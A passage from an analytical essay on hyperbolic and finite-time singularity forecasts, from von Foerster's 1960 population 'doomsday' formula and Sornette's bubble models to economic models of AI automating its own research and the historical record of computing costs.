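The best-known of these dates has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of the world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals in a crowded environment compete, whereas people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. The method of least squares gave

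N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. This corresponds to an r of about 2, and the estimates typically deviated from the curve by 7%. The decimal 0.87 falls on 13 November, a Friday, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way.

The 1960 formula gives a world population of 76 billion for the middle of 2024, while the UN (2024) estimated 8.2 billion. Shortly before the date on which the formula reaches infinity, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

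According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate peaked at over 2% in 1963 and fell below 1% by 2020. Yet Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the formula held until the 1990s. The formula required growth of only 1.6% in 1963, so the population rose above the curve, which then took decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the population totals would have noticed the failure about thirty years after growth had peaked.

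When r = 2, 1/A falls along a straight line and reaches zero at t*, so two population counts are enough to calculate that date. The table shows how the date moved, using the UN estimate for 2024 and the years in which the population passed each billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

| Two counts | Years left after the second count | Date of infinity |
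|---|---|---|
| 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 | 123 | 2050 |
| 2 billion in 1927, 3 billion in 1960 | 66 | 2026 |
| 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974 | 42 | 2016 |
| 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 | 52 | 2039 |
| 5 billion in 1987, 6 billion in 1999 | 60 | 2059 |
| 6 billion in 1999, 8.2 billion in 2024 | 68 | 2092 |

If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the number of years left until the curve reached infinity would have fallen by one each year. Instead, it has risen since 1974. An observer in 1974 who extrapolated from the two latest counts would have expected the curve to reach infinity in 2016.

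Von Foerster and colleagues claimed a kind of track record for their method. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against their own predicted date of 2026, so the shrinking errors show only that the fits were converging on that date, not that the date was right.

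In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) cite the same passage to argue that the predicted date depends on where the data end. But they misread it as meaning that Charlemagne would have expected a singularity in 300 years, around 1100, and Napoleon in 30 years. The 1960 paper contains no such failed predictions, although the table above supports their general argument.

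Bellina and colleagues also fitted a hyperbola to the population from 1000 to 2020, and found that it reaches infinity in 2084, with an error of 0.6 years. The UN, by contrast, expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The 0.6-year error is the uncertainty in the date if growth is hyperbolic with r = 2, and doesn't include the chance that this assumption is wrong.

Von Foerster and colleagues made the date in their 1960 paper conditional on growth continuing as before, and they discussed halving the birth rate to prevent that outcome, so it would be unfair to treat the date as a sincere prediction. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, considers the 1960 paper tongue-in-cheek.

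### Oscillations and the date 2052

Johansen and Sornette applied the method to world population since year 0, estimates of world output, and share indices, including a Dow Jones index going back to 1790. They found that very different dates fitted the data almost equally well. A simple curve reached infinity in 2078 for population and in about 2068 for the Dow Jones.

To narrow the range, they added log-periodic oscillations, which are waves that speed up as the date approaches:

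(t* − t)^β cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ).

The exponent β sets how the height of the waves changes, ω sets their spacing and φ shifts them in time. The cosine completes a cycle whenever the time left before t* shrinks by the factor λ = exp(2π/ω). If λ is 2 and t* is 2050, for instance, peaks might come in 1970, 2010, 2030 and 2040. Three successive peaks are enough to calculate t*, so the oscillations offer a second way to estimate it, but the result is sensitive to small changes in their timing. Moving the third peak from 2030 to 2033 changes t* from 2050 to 2064.

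With oscillations included, the best population fit gave 2056 and another gave 2079. Johansen and Sornette then repeated the fit on eight versions of the series, most of them with a few points removed from one end. Seven versions supported a date of 2052 ± 10. The exception, which ended in 1970, came closest to a real advance forecast because it left out the most recent decades, so its result deserves more weight than any one of the other seven.

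A more elaborate formula fitted to the Dow Jones gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette had discarded most of the candidate fits because their parameters lay outside a range they considered plausible, based partly on earlier crashes. They regard the agreement between the population and economic data as strong support, but the two are not fully independent. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so output before then mostly reflects population.

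The same fit also forecast that the Dow Jones, then around 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. This is a reasonable forecast over two decades, but steady growth of 6.7% a year would also have led to 38,000 in 2019. The 2026 figure is a better test of acceleration, since it requires growth of about 15% a year after 2019.

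### Bubbles and dragon kings

Sornette's group has used log-periodic curves mainly to detect financial bubbles. When investors copy one another, a rising price attracts buyers, who push it up faster. Sornette and Cauwels suggest that the oscillations arise because trend followers carry the price too far, after which investors who care about an asset's underlying value push it back. Their formula for the logarithm of the price is

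A + (t* − t)^m [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) − φ)],

with m usually between 0 and 1. The price stays finite at t*, but its growth rate becomes infinite. They treat t* as the most probable time for the bubble to end, whether in a crash or in a milder correction.

Sornette has also proposed that some extreme events are more predictable than ordinary ones. In many records, the number of events above a given size falls as a power of that size. Suppose one event in 10 is larger than 10, one in 100 is larger than 100, and so on. Then the largest of 1,000 events will typically be around 1,000 in size, and the chance that any of them exceeds 100,000 is about 1%. If a large event starts like a small one and just keeps growing, nobody can recognise it early. But an event far too large for the pattern may have a separate cause, such as investors who have all begun to move together. Sornette calls such events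 dragon kings and argues that the separate cause may leave detectable traces as it builds up, including super-exponential growth. This is plausible for a market in which investors gradually start to copy one another, but not for a large external shock.

Sornette and Cauwels cite several of the group's forecasts. In June 2005, it warned that the US housing market would change radically by mid-2006, and prices peaked early in 2006. In 2008, it gave an 80% probability that the oil price would fall sharply within a stated period, and it did. It also warned of a reversal in the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the euro in 2011. The group began systematic real-time tests in 2009, and by 2014 it was monitoring more than 25,000 price series daily.

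These forecasts were made in advance, unlike most curve fits. However, Sornette and Cauwels present only successes and don't count hits, misses and false alarms. With 25,000 series, a method that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would raise 25 false alarms a day.

Critics object that a curve with seven adjustable parameters can fit price series that are not bubbles, and that the date it predicts may shift when the analyst changes the starting point. Sornette and Cauwels acknowledge that the curve could fit well by chance. They therefore fit it over many time windows and look at the spread of predicted dates, which shows whether the date is unstable but does not prove that a bubble exists.

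### Twelve thousand years of economic output

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the hyperbolic curve a firmer basis in economics. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. If all four double in a generation, output doubles because of the extra inputs and doubles again because better technology makes them more productive, bringing it to 4. Reinvestment then quadruples too, which raises all four from 2 to 6. This tripling raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates because everyone can use a new idea at once, unlike a plough, which only one farmer can use at a time.

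Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to this kind of growth, so that a plague or an early invention could change the later path. He fitted the model to estimates of world output, which rose from about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, and estimated r at 1.55. The median path simulated from 2019 reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

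Under the fitted model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This shows how little a probability means when it assumes the model is correct, and Roodman himself calls the predicted future impossible. The predicted date also changed considerably with other reasonable choices of data.

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2047 |
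| The same, with three much older estimates added | 2041 |
| With the older estimates, and every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2000 only | 2031 |
| Another economist's estimates of output for the same period | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

Adding data from 2000 to 2019 postponed the date by 16 years. The model fit output per person so poorly that the median simulated path reached infinity before 6600 BCE.

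Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts. Without the random shocks, a curve with r = 1.55 that reached infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and a curve with the same r growing at that rate in 2019 would reach infinity in about 2069.

Roodman also tested how well the model would have forecast each observation from earlier data alone. Fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 5% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, even though the model was by then fitted to the preceding observations as well. The model therefore would not have forecast the industrial revolution, the most important acceleration in the period with reasonably good data. Since 1990, output has been unusually low compared with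 the model's forecasts.

The usual graph makes such failures hard to see because it plots time as the number of years before t*, on a logarithmic scale. If t* is 2050, the thousand years from 0 to 1000 take up about as much width as the fifty years from 1950 to 2000. On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on a straight line. A curve can therefore fit the data well even if it would not have helped anyone forecast the abrupt transitions in it.

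### Milestones and computing

Other forecasters have fitted hyperbolas to lists of major events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis popularised a list of 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. Alexander Panov, another physicist, compiled a list of 20. The method treats the inverse of the time between successive milestones as the speed of progress, so a gap of 50 years counts as 0.02 milestones a year. In earlier fits, the curve reached infinity in 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second. Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and obtained 2058 ± 18 and 2016 ± 3.

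Part of the first change may come from a dating error. Bellina and colleagues place the transistor, the structure of DNA and the start of the Cold War in 1970, but all three date from about 1947 to 1953. If their whole list is 20 years late, the curve should reach infinity in 2038.

A more serious problem is that people choose the milestones after the fact and remember recent events in more detail. If someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so progress seems to reach infinity at about the present day. A scholar in 1500 who chose milestones the same way would have found a singularity around 1500. The Kurzweil–Modis list has three milestones in its last hundred years and none between two billion and one billion years ago. The list cannot show whether progress really was that much slower then, because the people who compiled it decided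 what counted as a milestone.

The prediction that a curve will reach infinity also depends on treating progress as continuous. Bellina and colleagues recalculated the Kurzweil–Modis series one milestone at a time, with each gap determined by the speed at the previous milestone. The next two milestones then came in about 2045 and 2065, so the series continued past 2058 without reaching infinity. In their data on US patents, which are more closely related to computing than milestones such as the birth of galaxies, twentieth-century growth was only exponential and did not lead to a singularity.

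Kurzweil's best-known date for the singularity, 2045, does not come from a hyperbola. He extrapolated the falling price of computing to a time when machines would vastly exceed the combined power of human brains. Kendiukhov notes that Kurzweil's estimates support a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of A. The solution is then a double exponential,

A = exp(exp(c + kt)),

where c depends on the starting value. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Such a curve can say when computing will cross a chosen level, if the trend continues, but it has no special date of its own at which a transition should occur.

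### Does the date mark a change of regime?

Defenders of these curves know that nothing will become infinite. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and Kendiukhov defends infinity as a way to model a breakthrough or a disaster. This is reasonable in some physical systems, such as a drop hanging from a tap. The drop's neck thins faster and faster, and the drop breaks off at about the time the equation for the thinning fails.

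The reply is harder to test for human history. Johansen and Sornette date the transition to 2052 but interpret the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as its beginning, because the 80-year gap is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. Had growth continued to accelerate, they could have counted that as support too. A margin of 80 years on either side of 2052 runs from 1972 to 2132, and it is hard to find a period of that length since 1500 without a major change in population or the economy.

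Bellina and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the equations contain no resource limits or other limits on growth, so t* cannot show when one will take effect. Birth rates, for example, fell for reasons that the 1960 formula leaves out. t* also doesn't show the direction of the change. When Roodman let economic activity deplete natural resources in a simulation, output began to explode and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

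A hyperbola provides a deadline, because the pattern must break before t* if the fit is right. Population growth slowed more than sixty years before the deadline set in 1960. An advance forecast would also have to state which growth rate will change, when and in which direction. World history will provide very few chances to score such forecasts, but financial markets provide many. Counting all the log-periodic alarms, including those that no crash followed, would therefore test the idea much sooner than waiting for 2052.

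## Models of AI speeding up its own development

Unlike a hyperbola fitted to past data, models of AI research start from a specific cause of accelerating growth. People use AI systems to find better ways of building AI, and the resulting systems, which are more capable or cheaper to run, help find further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

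AI can speed up its own development through better hardware or better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a better AI system can start doing research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Many recent models therefore hold hardware fixed to test whether software alone could make progress accelerate. Definitions of an explosion vary. In that paper, it means compressing years of progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, so a forecast of the first kind of explosion could come true even if the second kind is impossible.

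### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple version of the loop in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose that AI systems take over the research that keeps this going, and that their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

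2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The model therefore has a finite-time singularity.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also describes a refinement by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who found that the series can end in finite time even if speeds do not double with each generation. If successive generations of machines are 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, they take 24, 6, 2.7 and 1.5 months to produce their successors, and the series ends after about 3.3 years. But if they are only 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, they take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, and the total grows without limit. This endless series starts with the same two intervals as Solomonoff's, 24 and 12 months, so someone who had seen only those could not tell which series it was.

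Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists usually represent this difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology. In models of AI, this is usually software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of hardware can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate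 of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as technology improves.

Now let AI systems do all the research. If C is the amount of hardware devoted to it, the labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the hyperbolic growth law that Roodman and others fitted to history, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the additional AI researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the second takes 5.2 months and infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months. If the two values are swapped, the second doubling takes 6.9 months and each later one takes longer still.

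Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect (1 − β in the equation above) and the effect of more capable AI on research (λ). Either effect can change over time, so an acceleration may begin and later end.

Ord points out that this models only an explosion in AI labour, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

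### How large are the returns to software research?

Researchers can test whether λ exceeds β before AI takes over research, because ideas also get harder to find for human researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define the returns to software research as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model this equals λ/β, so growth accelerates if the returns are above 1.

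Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after 8 months if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

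Eth and Davidson estimated the returns by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, mostly using analyses by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
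| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is particularly rough. It is the 28% yearly improvement of a typical algorithm divided by the 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. The estimate for computer vision is more relevant to AI, but its range includes values below 1. It also measures the efficiency of training AI systems rather than running them, and counts researchers as if they were equally productive.

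Eth and Davidson first raised their best guess to between 1 and 4, because such figures omit new capabilities and many improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more hardware every year, which let them run more and larger experiments. These adjustments are informed judgements, and they are larger than the gap between the computer vision estimate and the threshold of 1.

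The final range covers very different outcomes. Suppose that AI has just automated all research and the first doubling takes a month. With returns of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so in the model software improvement becomes infinite after about three and a half months. With returns of 0.5, doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 months, so software improves 16-fold in 15 months and more and more slowly after that. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion reasonably likely if nobody intervenes, but they are not confident.

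Progress could look abrupt even if it eventually fizzled, so a forecaster can expect an abrupt transition without believing in a singularity. With returns of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, compared with about fourfold at the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, questions the assumption that progress depends on a power of A. He starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Since A takes a time of dA/f(A) to rise by a small amount dA, the time it takes to rise from A₀ to infinity is

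t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. Every exponent above 1 meets the condition, so in the standard economic model all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity.

But some super-exponential growth does not. Consider

dA/dt = A log A.

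Kurzweil's double exponential follows from the equation dA/dt = A log A. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord suggests that such growth might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another.

A tiny change to the equation, such as replacing A log A with A(log A)^1.01, satisfies the blow-up condition and restores the singularity. When A is a million, the new formula gives a rate of progress less than 3% higher, and no existing measure of AI research is anywhere near accurate enough to detect the difference.

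### Generation time

The equations above also assume that every improvement speeds up research instantly. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can help build the next one. The generation time is how long one full cycle takes.

Suppose that each cycle takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years, but it remains finite after any number of cycles. Under the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one year. If there is a minimum cycle time, no finite growth per cycle can produce a singularity, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period.

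Ord therefore lets the generation time vary. Let Tₙ be the duration of cycle n and ΔAₙ the gain in capability during that cycle. His theorem is that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity.

The first condition means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and the second that the gains add up to more than any limit. A singularity requires both, no matter how easily one of them is met. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum diverges, so there is no singularity even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1/n, which would add only about 14 units to A over the first million cycles.

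Doubling times cannot replace generation times in this test. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 8 in the second and 4 in the third, and continues towards zero. An analyst who tracked only doubling times might predict a singularity, even though each generation still takes a year.

Eth and Davidson suggest that AI developers could keep shortening the loop. For example, if training takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger system. Ord expects the loop to reach some minimum length. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, take only seconds, but he thinks they would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

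If the generation time has such a floor and each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. It is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times approach the floor, growth is exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it nears a ceiling. The ceiling might come from a shortage of training data or the limits of silicon chips, well below the limits of intelligence itself. On a logarithmic graph, the first three phases would look like a trend break, with a straight line bending into a steeper one.

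### What a forecaster could measure

In a simple model of AI speeding up its own development, the first cycle of improvement takes 12 months, each later cycle is 25% shorter, and capability rises by 50% per cycle. If this pattern continues indefinitely, capability reaches infinity after 48 months. If instead no cycle can be shorter than one month, capability has risen about 130-fold by then and keeps growing by 50% a month. The two scenarios are identical for the first 44 months, so even perfect measurements during that time could not distinguish them.

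Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Many analysts would nonetheless take the first three months as a sign of hyperbolic growth. Growth observed over a finite period can neither establish nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how the process behaves all the way to infinity.

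Forecasts about the next year or two need less information. If a 1% rise in A currently raises the rate of progress by more than 1%, this is some evidence that progress will accelerate in the near future, and that forecast can be scored. Ord also recommends watching how this ratio changes, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times for both initial training and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

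Whether growth looks super-exponential also depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking a logarithm can therefore remove super-exponential growth, but not a singularity. Other measures can reach infinity without implying unlimited capability. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning or creativity.

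### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so having more AI researchers may not help much if the hardware is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled research effort as a combination of compute K and labour L. With equal weights, their formula is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

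where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose that K and L are both 1 and labour then increases a thousandfold. With σ = 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. With σ = 0.5, it merely doubles, and no further amount of labour can raise it beyond that.

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

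To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their compute per employee between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. They then estimated σ again, assuming that research requires experiments nearly as large as the leading models, so that experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. This second estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

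The data are too weak to settle which result is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training, because they had a figure for this ratio only for OpenAI in 2024.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware. This works if small experiments are enough, but not if experiments have to match the leading models, because the same software gains also increase the effective size of those models. A stronger reply is that AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, small experiments could easily miss breakthroughs that help only at large scale.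 In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss such breakthroughs, including the transformer, the design behind most language models.

Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. If a research project has ten equally long steps and AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project goes twice as fast. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous, it goes ten times as fast, and automating the last step removes this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a less extreme case, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Years of modest acceleration would therefore not rule out a sudden acceleration later, although the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

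### Is the loop strong enough today?

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, faster progress requires exponentially more money and compute, and there is no sign yet of an acceleration. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

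Cunningham and colleagues also find the loop too weak to sustain itself, but by a much smaller margin. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if a one-point ECI gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. Naam cites the same model, so the disagreement probably comes from the input data. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, see evidence that the figure is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

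Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion in the basic model, where it becomes impossible only if β is at least as large as λ. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but this shows only that β is positive, which is already an assumption of every model in this debate. Naam's point about the missing acceleration is also in dispute, because METR has since attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

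The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will follow the path of mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. His reason is that AI research also rewards persistence and has results that a machine can check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though he accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities that matter in most jobs. The comparison with mathematics is most convincing for research that needs only small experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's hardware.

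## The historical record of computing

Computing became far faster long before AI could contribute, so its history can show how often abrupt transitions happen and whether anyone forecast them. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates the speed and cost of 253 ways of calculating, from clerks working by hand in 1850 to personal computers in 2006.

No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. He compared the earliest machines by how fast they added, and later ones by standard sets of tasks. As a check, he had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in his chained index.

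Over the whole period, the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of calculation fell about 7-trillion-fold, with nearly all of the decline after the mid-1940s.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, indistinguishable from zero | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
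| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus's best estimate for the first break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. A second acceleration, around 1985, is also statistically clear. The slowdown of the 1970s is borderline, and he could not explain it.

Data from before 1945 are poor. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, and Nordhaus considers only 12 of the 32 early technologies reasonably reliable. But errors of that size cannot explain the break. The best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the typical machine of the 1950s was more than 100,000 times as fast.

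People at the time could easily have missed the leap in computing speed. In 1946, the year the US Army unveiled the electronic computer ENIAC, a Japanese abacus champion in Tokyo beat an American soldier with an electric calculator in four of five contests. At least one person had forecast a leap, however. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed the US government's wartime research, wrote in *As We May Think* that future calculating machines would be electrical and at least 100 times as fast as existing ones. He gave no date. Engineers had been building ENIAC in secret since 1943, so insiders knew much more about what was coming than anyone could have learned from a century of price data.

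### A break or a smooth acceleration?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, question whether there was a break at all. They studied data storage, transmission and calculation, each measured both in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and all of them contain only record-setting technologies. Nagy and colleagues fitted the curve

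y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance and α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an exponential. Otherwise the doubling time changes by λ ln 2 years per year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of 10 years would shrink to about 3 years over a century and reach zero some 44 years later. The curve is the hyperbola that other forecasters fitted to population, with an exponent r of 1 − λ.

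In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so growth was faster than exponential. Nagy and colleagues considered the dates at which the fitted curves reach infinity far too uncertain to be useful. They then fitted two exponentials joined at a break, and compared the curves with a score that penalises extra parameters. The version with a break scored better in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential came a close third. The differences were too small to distinguish an abrupt transition from smooth acceleration, even with a century or more of data.

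Nordhaus's figures support a break in the trend, at least for calculation. If doubling times had shrunk smoothly, each decade would have been faster than the one before, but progress slowed between 1945 and 1985. Still, Nagy and colleagues are right to warn that anyone who allows one break has no reason to rule out another.

### Error bars for a steady trend

Between breaks, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend and estimate how far off the result is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to do this. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

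y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average of the last m yearly changes as an estimate of μ, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to the current value. Two errors arise. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ also has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The total is

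K²(τ + τ²/m).

When τ exceeds m, the error in the estimated trend outweighs the future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecasts with what happened next. They had cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each, they took six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the starting point forward one year at a time, and made 6,391 forecasts in all.

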